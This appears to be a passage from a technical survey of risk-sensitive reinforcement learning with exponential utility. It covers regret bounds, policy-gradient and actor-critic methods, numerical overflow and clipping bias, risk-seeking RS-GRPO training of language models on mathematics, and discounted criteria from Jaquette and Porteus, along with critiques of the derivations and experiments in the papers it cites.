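Their two algorithms, one based on value iteration and one on Q-learning, treat rarely tried actions as better than the data suggest, so that the agent explores them. A risk-seeking agent adds a bonus to its estimate of U. A risk-averse agent subtracts the bonus, because a smaller U then means a higher value. For S states and A actions, and with b for the size of β without its sign, the value-iteration algorithm has a regret of at most

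(exp(3bH²) − 1)/(bH²) × √(H⁴S²AK),

up to constants and logarithms. The √K means that the average regret per episode tends to zero. But for b = ln 2 and ten steps, the exponential is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Even an agent that learns nothing has a regret of at most KH, so with two states and two actions this bound is uninformative until about 10¹⁸⁰ episodes.

The 2021 paper traces the H² to two causes. The first proof followed errors in V from step to step, and converting between V and U at each step can multiply an error by exp(bH). Errors in U itself grow by a factor of only exp(βr) per step, which compounds to at most exp(bH) over the whole episode. The bonus was also too large. It was the same at every step, although U has a smaller range when fewer steps remain. Fei and colleagues therefore scale it to the remaining steps. With β = ln 2 and ten steps, its multiplier falls from 1,023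 at the first step to 1 at the last. The new bound for value iteration is

(exp(bH) − 1)/(bH) × √(H⁴S²AK),

which becomes informative after about 17 million episodes in the same example.

The 2020 paper also proves a lower bound with a factor of exp(bH/2) for any algorithm whose regret grows like √K. *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (2022) corrects this bound and proves another for β above 0. The new bound also grows with the number of states and actions but has the smaller exponent βH/6. Some exponential dependence on bH is therefore unavoidable.

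Suppose a policy earns 10 over ten steps, except in one episode out of 1,024, when it earns nothing. The mean reward falls by only 0.01, but with β = −ln 2, V falls from 10 to 9. An agent needs about a thousand episodes to see one such failure. In general, failures with probability exp(−bH) are common enough to matter, and an agent needs about exp(bH) episodes to see one.

Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, ask how many episodes an agent needs to find a policy whose V is within ε of the best. Earlier results gave a factor of exp(2bH) in this number. They reduce it to exp(bG), where G is the largest total reward possible in an episode, and prove a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors when ε is small. In the ten-step example, the factor falls from about a million to about a thousand. Their algorithm bases its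 bonuses mainly on the estimated variance of U instead of the range of U. The same analysis improves the leading term of the regret bound.

| Regret bound | Exponential factor | b = ln 2, H = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper, Fei and colleagues (2020) | exp(3bH²) | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| Upper, Fei and colleagues (2021) | exp(bH) | 1,024 |
| Upper, Essakine and Vernade, if G = H | exp(bH/2) | 32 |
| Lower, *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* | exp(bH/6) | 3.2 |

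These bounds all describe worst cases. Essakine and Vernade show that the difficulty of evaluating a particular policy depends on the variance of exp(βR) divided by its squared mean. Their upper bound on this ratio is 1,022 in the ten-step example, but the ratio for the persistent chain is 2.2. Learning to evaluate this chain over ten steps is therefore far easier than the general bounds suggest.

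### Weighting actions by the exponentiated return

Large problems have too many states for a table at every step. One alternative is to represent the policy by a neural network and adjust it after whole episodes. The standard method, REINFORCE, changes the probability of each action taken in proportion to the reward that followed it. Nass, Belousov and Peters used the entropic risk in policy search of this kind in 2019. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, study the update

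θ ← θ + (η/β) exp(βRₜ) ∇ ln μ(aₜ | xₜ),

where Rₜ is the discounted reward from step t onwards.

Their main test is Cart-Pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns 1 for every step, up to 200. With β = −0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the first action of a full episode gets a weight of −0.0017. If the pole falls after ten steps, the weight is −3.8. Every weight is negative, so the agent makes each action it took less likely, and it learns almost entirely from failures. With β = 0.1, the weights are about 58,000 and 26, so it learns almost entirely from successes.

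The derivation by Noorani and colleagues wrongly drops the rewards earned before step t. Ordinary REINFORCE can ignore these rewards because they only add a term with mean zero, but under the exponential criterion they multiply the weight. This factor changes how much each state contributes to the gradient, because past rewards are not independent of the state in which the agent acts. Noorani and colleagues justify dropping it only on the grounds that past rewards are independent of later actions. Omitting the factor can reverse the gradient when states share parameters, as in the repair problem.

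For example, suppose a coin toss costs the agent either 3 or 0, and one parameter sets the probability of an action after both outcomes. After a cost of 3, the action lowers the remaining cost from 1 to 0. After a cost of 0, it raises the remaining cost from 0 to 2. With α = ln 2, the expected exponential of the total cost is 6 if the agent always takes the action and 8.5 if it never does, so it should take the action. If the update ignores the past cost, these values become 2.5 and 1.5, and the update makes the action less likely.

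Noorani and colleagues also propose R-AC, an actor-critic algorithm that updates before an episode ends. Its critic network estimates U from the target exp(βr + γ ln U(next state)), which is an approximation unless the discount factor γ is 1. Its actor adjusts each action's probability by the difference between the target and the estimate. The published formula divides this difference by the absolute value of β, but it should divide by β itself, because otherwise the update would favour bad outcomes when β is negative.

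### Poles of the wrong length

Noorani and colleagues trained the Cart-Pole agents with a pole of length 0.5, then tested them with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. Training lasted 2,000 episodes and each test lasted 1,000, with ten independent runs.

At the pole length used in training, ordinary REINFORCE and the versions with β = −0.1 and β = 0.1 did not differ significantly in mean reward or in the average of the worst tenth of outcomes. The risk-sensitive versions learned faster, and their worst outcomes stayed good over a wider range of pole lengths, especially with β = −0.1. The actor-critic methods also did not differ significantly in mean reward, although the risk-neutral one needed 5,000 training episodes to reach that level. R-AC varied less from run to run. It was also more robust to longer poles, much more so with negative β and slightly more so with positive β.

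Risk aversion can explain only part of this, since positive values of β helped too. The actor-critic experiments also used very small values, such as β = −0.001. If a policy's total reward has a standard deviation of 50, this β puts V only about 1.25 below the mean. Some of the benefit probably comes from how the exponential changes the size of the updates during training.

On Acrobot, a double pendulum that the agent must swing up to a given height, plain REINFORCE failed to learn. It succeeded with a baseline, an estimate of the expected return that is subtracted to reduce noise in the updates. The exponential versions did about as well without a baseline.

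### Values too large or too small for the computer

Larger magnitudes of β can make U too large or too small for single-precision numbers, the usual choice for neural networks. With a return of 200 and β = 1, U is about 7 × 10⁸⁶, but the largest single-precision number is about 3 × 10³⁸. With β = −1, U is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is rounded to zero. A discount factor of 0.99 limits the return on Cart-Pole to 100, but e¹⁰⁰ is still too large.

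Small values of U slow learning well before they become zero. With β = −1, returns of 10 and 20 correspond to U = 0.000045 and U = 0.000000002. A network that outputs zero for both has a squared error of about 10⁻⁹, so its gradient is almost zero and it hardly learns to tell them apart.

Granados and Pacheco demonstrated both failures on Cart-Pole in 2026. They trained a network to estimate U directly, with β set to −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1. The estimates and gradients were almost zero when β was negative, and orders of magnitude larger than those of a standard deep Q-network when it was positive. Only one of the four settings produced an optimal policy. Tabular learning can also fail, as it did on a ten-by-ten grid with a cliff to avoid, where the values for β = −10 became so extreme that the learned policy never reached its destination.

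Their algorithm, rsEAC, uses a network whose output q estimates ln U, so it never has to store U itself. Let y be βr plus the network's output for the next state, so that the target for U is exp(y). The network still minimises the squared error between exp(q) and exp(y), which keeps the target unbiased. Apart from its sign, the gradient is

exp(m) × (1 − exp(−|q − y|)) × ∇q, where m = q + max(q, y).

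The middle factor lies between 0 and 1, but exp(m) can become very large. Each update uses a minibatch, a random selection of stored transitions. If β is positive, rsEAC subtracts the largest m in the minibatch from all the others, and if β is negative, it subtracts the smallest. It then clips the results to between −5 and 5. With negative β, the factor that replaces exp(m) therefore lies between 1 and e⁵, or about 148. With these changes, rsEAC learned optimal policies on Cart-Pole for all four values of β.

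### Whether clipping changes the solution

When the outcome is random, the estimate q settles where the upward and downward corrections balance, and this point generally depends on how much weight each outcome gets. If only one next state and reward are possible, the gradient is zero only when q equals the target y, whatever the weights. Cart-Pole is a task of this kind, so success on it does not rule out a bias when outcomes are random.

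Suppose a risk-averse agent is in a state where y is 0 with probability 0.999 and 10, the bad outcome, with probability 0.001. The correct q is ln(0.999 + 0.001e¹⁰) = 3.14. If the smallest m in the minibatch comes from this state, the good outcome has a weight of 1 and the bad one has a weight of at most 148. The estimate then settles at 0.16. The risk-neutral value is 0.01, so clipping has removed most of the risk aversion.

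Other states in the minibatch can make the error worse. If one of them has a much smaller m, both outcomes reach the upper limit and get the same weight. Even if the bad outcome has a probability of 0.1, the estimate then settles at 0.12, compared with a correct value of 7.70 and a mean of 1. The cap of Moharrami and colleagues causes a similar bias, but their cap grows during learning so that the bias disappears, whereas the limit of 5 is fixed.

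Granados and Pacheco prove exact formulas for the policy gradient and prove that an approximate version improves tabular policies. Both results assume correct values, so they do not cover the clipped critic. The approximate version also takes its states from stored data instead of the twisted distribution, which can reverse the gradient in the same way. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that their changes may not stabilise learning in every setting.

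### Simulated robots

Granados and Pacheco also tested rsEAC on three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The robots could earn reward by moving in either direction, but the reward was noisy on one side of the track. The noise had mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 for Swimmer and HalfCheetah, and 7 for Ant. Training lasted a million steps, with ten runs per method, and β was −0.05, −0.01 or −0.0025.

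The rsEAC agents rarely entered the noisy regions. They earned a higher average return than R-AC on all three tasks. They did about as well as mean-variance policy iteration, which penalises the variance of per-step rewards, on Swimmer and HalfCheetah, and better on Ant. In a simpler pendulum task, rsEAC avoided the noisy region with β = −1 and sought it out with β = 1, while R-AC learned poor policies with both values.

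These results show that the algorithm responds to risk in tasks where R-AC is unstable, but the risk in these tasks is very simple. The noise is normal and independent from step to step, so the exponential criterion subtracts a fixed amount for every step in the noisy region, as a variance penalty would. With a standard deviation of 10, this amount is 2.5 for β = −0.05 and 0.125 for β = −0.0025. The noise does not create rare disasters or long bad spells, where the exponential criterion differs most from a variance penalty and clipping does the most damage.

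### Risk-seeking language models

*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses positive β to train language models on mathematics problems. The model writes several answers to each problem, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. GRPO, a common training method, makes answers with above-average reward more likely. This improves the accuracy of a single answer but makes the model's answers less varied, so the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct can fall.

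Their version, RS-GRPO, replaces "reward minus average reward" with

(1/β) × (exp(βr) / average of exp(βr) − 1).

The whole answer counts as one step, so there is no Bellman equation to solve. The exponentials are also harmless, because they cannot exceed about 3,000 even with β = 8, the largest value in the main experiments.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the new formula equals the old one multiplied by a factor that depends only on the model's accuracy on the problem. With β = 2 and 16 answers, the factor is 2.28 if one answer is correct and 0.46 if 15 are. On any single problem, a more accurate policy scores higher whatever the value of β. The risk parameter only makes hard problems count more than easy ones, so "risk-seeking" has a narrower meaning here than in the earlier examples.

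The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over six benchmarks, with one attempt and with 32.

| Model | GRPO, 1 | RS-GRPO, 1 | GRPO, 32 | RS-GRPO, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.4 | 21.3 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.6 | 28.6 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.7 | 30.3 | 48.1 | 53.1 |

Across all their experiments, Jiang and colleagues report an average gain of about four percentage points with 32 attempts. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, two earlier methods designed for multiple attempts did better with 32 attempts, at 51.0% and 49.8%, but solved only about 26% with one. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, RS-GRPO improved on GRPO but did not beat the original model with many attempts.

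A small experiment suggests why positive β can help. An agent chose among 100 actions and initially favoured one with a reward of 0.6, although another had a reward of 1. It found the better action only when β was at least 4, and very large values slowed learning. The language models trained with a higher β solved more of the training problems at least once, but their average reward rose more slowly. Jiang and colleagues recommend β = 2 as a compromise.

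## Discounted returns: from the recursions of 1975 to the learning rules of 2026

Most reinforcement learning discounts future costs. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so discounted problems, like episodic tasks, have no eigenvalue to find. Discounting still complicates exponential utility because it makes the agent's risk aversion depend on the time step.

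### Why the risk parameter shrinks

Let W(x; α) be the entropic risk, with parameter α, of the discounted total cost from state x, and let X(x; α) = exp(αW(x; α)) be the expected exponential. After the first step, the remaining cost is γ times a discounted total that starts afresh in the next state. Multiplying that total by γ has the same effect as multiplying α by γ, so

X(x; α) = exp(αc(x)) Σ P(x, y) X(y; αγ).

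The values at α depend on the values at αγ, which depend on those at αγ², and so on indefinitely. These equations all coincide only at α = 0. Intuitively, discounting makes a gamble over costs ten steps away smaller, and an agent with constant risk aversion minds small gambles less. For the persistent chain with γ = 0.9 and α = ln 2, working backwards through these equations gives a direct value W of 5.02 from Calm and 7.99 from Bad, compared with expected costs of 3.21 and 6.79.

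The best action can therefore change over time, even though the problem stays the same. Suppose again that a repair in Bad costs 1 extra and raises the chance of leaving from 0.1 to 0.5. With γ = 0.9, always repairing is optimal for α up to about 0.26. With α = ln 2, the agent should wait during the first ten steps and order repairs from the eleventh, when the parameter has fallen to 0.24.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz work through an example that Jaquette published in 1976. The discount factor is 0.5, and every second step the agent chooses between two gambles. Valued at the time of the choice, gamble f pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, while g pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise. With α = 1, g is better only while the accumulated discount is above 0.456, which holds only at the first choice. The best plan is to choose g first and f every time after that. This is worth 1.64, compared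 with 1.53 for always choosing g and 1.21 for always choosing f.

If the agent solved the problem again at its second choice without accounting for the time elapsed, it would take g again. The plan is consistent only if the agent treats the accumulated discount as part of its state.

### One rule from some date on

Jaquette also proved that, with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy is ultimately stationary, meaning that after finitely many steps it uses the same rule forever. Chung and Sobel showed in 1987 that the agent needs to know only the date and the current state.

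Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) report in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* that they could not reproduce two of the inequalities in Jaquette's proof and that a third is false as stated. Their own proof goes roughly as follows.

- For any two stationary policies, the difference between their expected exponentials is an analytic function of α. Unless it is zero everywhere, it has finitely many zeros in any bounded interval, so it keeps one sign when α is close enough to 0. Some policy u is therefore the best stationary policy for all small α.
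- Suppose that changing u's action in one state, for the first step only, helped for all small α. Making the same change for two steps, then three, and so on would never undo the gain. In the limit this gives a stationary policy that beats u, which is a contradiction.
- If no change to a single step helps, no sequence of changes does either. So u is optimal among all policies for every α up to some threshold α*.
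- The parameter shrinks by a factor γ per step, so it eventually falls below α* from any starting value.

Jaquette had taken the threshold from comparisons among stationary policies alone, but ruling out changes to a single step can require a smaller one.

The policy settles within about ln(α/α*)/ln(1/γ) steps, rounded up, or ten steps in the repair example. The agent usually doesn't know α* in advance, and Bäuerle and colleagues give an example in which α* jumps as the discount factor varies. With infinitely many states, there may be no optimal policy that settles.

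### Planning with a risk-neutral tail

If the model is known, a planner can use the fact that the parameter tends to 0. *RASR* (2022) computes the risk-neutral policy and its values, uses them after some time T′, and works backwards from T′ with the exact recursion.

Using the risk-neutral value for costs after T′ is much more accurate than ignoring them. Entropic risk exceeds the mean by about half the risk parameter times the variance. Both the parameter and the weight of the tail shrink like γ^T′, so the error shrinks like γ^(2T′), while ignoring the tail leaves an error of order γ^T′. On the persistent chain with T′ = 20, the risk-neutral tail is off by about 0.025, while ignoring the tail omits between 0.39 and 0.83, depending on the state at T′. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) also gives a performance bound for a policy planned with a finite horizon.

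Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, object that such a tail ignores the risk aversion that remains at T′. This objection matters little once T′ is past the date at which the optimal policy stops changing. The rule u in the proof above is also optimal at α = 0, so if the risk-neutral problem has a unique solution, the tail policy is optimal and only its values are slightly off. A bigger drawback is that the method needs the transition probabilities and a separate rule for every date up to T′.

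### Holding the parameter fixed

Porteus had proposed a way round the problem in 1975, which is to leave α unchanged when moving to the next state:

V(x) = c(x) + (1/α) ln Σ P(x, y) exp(αγV(y)).

This is a single equation for one table of values, and with actions it includes a minimum over them. The right-hand side is a contraction with factor γ, so the solution is unique, and some stationary policy is optimal. The critic of R-AC, the actor-critic algorithm in the previous section, samples the same recursion. Many papers write θ for αγ, so the last term becomes γ times the entropic risk of the next value with parameter θ.

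The drawback is that V is no longer the entropic risk of the discounted total, and it depends on when the agent learns what its costs will be. Suppose the agent will incur a cost of either 0 or 4 two steps from now, with equal probability, and γ = 0.9 and α = ln 2. If it learns the amount one step before incurring the cost, V is 2.39. If it learns the amount only when it incurs the cost, V is 2.44. An agent that minimizes V would therefore accept a small extra cost to learn the amount early, even though it cannot use the information. The direct value W is 2.39 in both cases.

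V is never below W. To see why, let Z be the exponential of α times the discounted total from the next step onwards. The direct criterion averages Z^γ, while Porteus's recursion first averages Z given the next state (and action) and then raises the result to the power γ. Since z^γ is a concave function of z, Jensen's inequality says that the second quantity is at least as large. Applying Porteus's recursion to the direct values therefore cannot lower them. Repeated application never lowers them either, and it converges to V. The persistent chain gives:

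| Criterion | From Calm | From Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted cost | 3.21 | 6.79 |
| Direct, W | 5.02 | 7.99 |
| Porteus, V | 5.87 | 8.74 |

Thoppe and colleagues prove this bound for every stationary policy. The best policy by Porteus's criterion therefore minimises an upper bound on the direct objective, but not necessarily the objective itself. In Jaquette's example, the best policy by Porteus's criterion is to use g forever.

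The two criteria can disagree about which stationary policy is better. In a counterexample by Thoppe and colleagues, action a gives a reward of 0 now and then 4 or 0 with equal probability, while action b gives 0.5 now and then 4 with probability 0.25. The choice recurs every second step, and α = 1. Under Porteus's criterion, b is better for every discount factor. Under the direct criterion, a is better once γ is close enough to 1, and the ratio of a's expected exponential to b's tends to zero as γ approaches 1.

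With γ close to 1, the parameter falls very slowly from α to 0, and the direct criterion averages over all the values it passes through. When the parameter is 1, a round of a is worth 0.67 and a round of b 0.78. On average over all parameters between 0 and 1, a round of a is worth 1.20 and a round of b 1.04.

By the same argument, (1 − γ)V tends to J as γ tends to 1, whereas (1 − γ)W tends to the average of J over all parameters from 0 to α. For the persistent chain, these limits are 0.865 and 0.743. Porteus's recursion is therefore the closer discounted counterpart of Howard and Matheson's long-run criterion, although it is the less natural way to value a discounted total.

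Thoppe and colleagues also give a case in which the two criteria nearly agree. If rewards are nonnegative and every stationary policy eventually reaches a set of states where nothing more happens, the optimal expected exponentials among stationary policies differ by at most K(1 − γ), where K bounds the expected time to reach that set. This guarantee can be weak, because a small difference between exponentials can correspond to a large difference in value. With α = 1, for example, a sure reward of 10 has an exponential of 0.00005, so a difference of 0.01 is large by comparison.

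### A safe action and a risky one

Thoppe and colleagues illustrate Porteus's criterion with γ = 0.9 and θ = 0.1. In the normal state, the safe action earns 0 and leaves the state unchanged. The risky action earns 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a bad state, where the reward is −10 at every step forever, for a value of −100.

A risk-neutral agent takes the risk because the expected loss is only 0.9 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.9 per attempt, less than the reward of 1. If the agent follows the best policy afterwards, the risky action is worth 0.917 and the safe one 0.826.

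For the risk-averse agent, the bad state gets a weight of exp(0.1 × 100) = 22,026. One per cent of this is 220, and the 99% chance of staying in the normal state, which has a value of 0, adds 0.99. The risky action is therefore worth

1 − (0.9/0.1) × ln(220.26 + 0.99) = 1 − 48.59 = −47.59.

The safe action is worth 0, so the agent plays safe forever.

Under the direct criterion with the same initial risk aversion, the agent also avoids the risk at first. But discounting shrinks the present value of the possible loss, and after about 38 steps the agent starts taking the risk at every opportunity, so it almost certainly ends up in the bad state. A designer who wants an agent to stay careful may well prefer Porteus's criterion here, despite its theoretical drawbacks.

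### Two learning rules

In 1998, Neuneier and Mihatsch thought a model-free algorithm for exponential utility with discounting was impossible. Thoppe and colleagues provide two such algorithms for Porteus's version of the problem.

They work with exponentials, as Borkar's Q-learning does. Let x(s, a) be exp(α × value) for action a in state s. The equation becomes x = F(x), where

F(x)(s, a) = exp(αc(s, a)) Σ P(y | s, a) [min x(y, b)]^γ.

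Without the power γ, F would be the tilted matrix with a minimum over actions, and the agent would have to divide by a reference value. With γ = 0.9, doubling every entry of x multiplies F(x) by only 2^0.9 = 1.87, so repeated updates remove errors of scale without that division.

F is a contraction with factor γ in the Thompson metric, which is the largest absolute difference between the logarithms of corresponding entries. If the corresponding entries of two tables differ by at most a factor of k, the minimum and the average preserve that bound, and the power reduces it to k^γ.

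The one-timescale rule updates a single table:

x(s, a) ← x(s, a) + η [exp(αc(s, a)) [min x(y, b)]^γ − x(s, a)].

As in Borkar's rule, the expectation is outermost, so one transition gives an unbiased target.

The two-timescale rule stores ordinary values and a second table, g. It updates g with larger steps to estimate the average of the exponential inside the logarithm, and moves the values slowly towards (1/α) ln g. The logarithm now acts on an average over many samples, so its bias disappears in the limit. As Thoppe and colleagues state it, this rule updates every value at every step, while the one-timescale rule updates only one entry.

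Both rules converge with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes meet suitable conditions. The one-timescale proof, like the proof for Borkar's rule, uses the smallest and largest ratios of an estimate to its correct value. Here the power γ drives both ratios to 1. While the smallest ratio m is below 1, it rises at a rate of at least a constant times m^γ − m, and the largest falls in the same way while it is above 1. Analyses of undiscounted learning may have to assume that the estimates stay bounded, but this proof does not need that assumption. If rewards or costs are at most R in size, every target lies between exp(−αR/(1 − γ)) and exp(αR/(1 − γ)) as long as the estimates do.

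### How fast the rules converge

Thoppe and colleagues proved a convergence rate for the two-timescale rule only with independent samples, and for the one-timescale rule only when the table has a single entry. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026) extended both results to full tables and to data from a single run.

The problem with the one-timescale rule is that F contracts distances between the logarithms of values, while the update averages the values themselves. A multiplicative update, x^(1−η) × target^η, would match the contraction, but it averages the logarithms of the targets, so for a fixed policy it would learn the risk-neutral values.

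Naskar and colleagues instead study the relative error, which is x divided by its correct value, minus 1. If every estimate is half its correct value, F returns 0.536 times the correct value, so the relative error shrinks by a factor of 0.93. If every estimate is a thousandth of its correct value, the relative error shrinks by a factor of only 0.999. F reduces the relative error from any permitted table, but by a factor γ_eff that can be very close to 1. This is enough for standard methods to give an expected error of order 1/√n after n updates, up to logarithmic factors.

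With data from a single run, step sizes of a/n achieve this rate only if a is large enough, and the required a depends on how often the agent visits each state and action. A user can avoid this problem by taking larger steps, such as n^(−0.6), and averaging all the estimates so far, but the proof then also requires each state to have a unique best action. The two-timescale rule reaches the same rate without averaging.

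### What the rates leave out

The constants in these bounds grow exponentially. They contain the ratio of the largest permitted estimate to the smallest, which is

exp(2αR/(1 − γ)) = exp(2θR/(γ(1 − γ))).

Doubling α or the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) squares this ratio. For the persistent chain with α = ln 2 and γ = 0.9, the ratio is 2²⁰, or about a million, so the one-timescale bound guarantees a relative error below 1 only after about 10¹² updates. In the safe-and-risky example, the ratio is 4.5 billion, and the same guarantee requires about 2 × 10¹⁹ updates.

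The ratio also determines γ_eff, which for the persistent chain is only about 0.000003 below 1. When all entries update together, the theorem with step sizes a/n requires a to be above about 175,000. The steps would then exceed 1 for the first 175,000 rounds, which can make an estimate negative. These figures are for the worst permitted table, in which estimates are a million times too small. Close to the solution, each application of F multiplies the error by about 0.9.

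The two-timescale constants are even larger. The required step sizes again start above 1, which can produce larger values, and accounting for these in the proof puts 1/(1 − γ)² in the exponent. For the persistent chain, the constant is of order 2²²⁰, or about 10⁶⁶. The theorem also applies only after e^(1/δ) steps, where δ is the share of steps the agent spends on its least-visited state-action pair. With 100 pairs visited equally often, that is about 10⁴³ steps. The theorems therefore establish the rate but give no useful estimate of how much data an agent needs.

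Some exponential growth is unavoidable, for the same reason as in episodic tasks. With γ = 0.9 and α = ln 2, a 1-in-512 chance of entering a state that costs 1 forever adds about 1 to the value. But noticing such a chance takes hundreds of visits, far fewer than 10¹². *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2025) and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) study how many samples Porteus's kind of criterion requires when the agent has a simulator.

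### The cliff walk

Naskar and colleagues also tested whether an agent trained with the rules learns sensibly cautious behaviour. The agent crosses a 4-by-12 grid from one bottom corner to the other, with a cliff between them. The reward is −1 for each step and −30 for a fall. The chance of slipping is 0.02 in the row beside the cliff, 0.8 in the middle row and zero in the top row. The discount factor is 0.9, and training lasted 500 episodes in each of ten runs.

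Risk-neutral Q-learning favoured the short route beside the cliff. With θ = 0.0001, the one-timescale rule behaved much the same. With θ = 10, both rules favoured routes further from the cliff, and the one-timescale rule varied less from run to run.

The two settings, θ = 0.0001 and θ = 10, are close to the extremes of the risk scale. A 2% chance of −30 has a mean of −0.6. An agent with the lower θ values it at −0.601, and one with the higher θ at −29.6, almost as if the fall were certain. The test shows that the rules work at both extremes, but not how they behave in between, where an agent must weigh a longer route against a small risk. At θ = 10, a single fall also multiplies a target by about 10¹⁴⁵, far beyond the single-precision range.

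The test also does not show how well the learned policies perform under the direct criterion. The theorem connecting the two criteria does not apply here because it assumes nonnegative rewards, and every reward on this grid is negative. The grid is small enough that the backward recursion with a risk-neutral tail could have provided the missing comparison.
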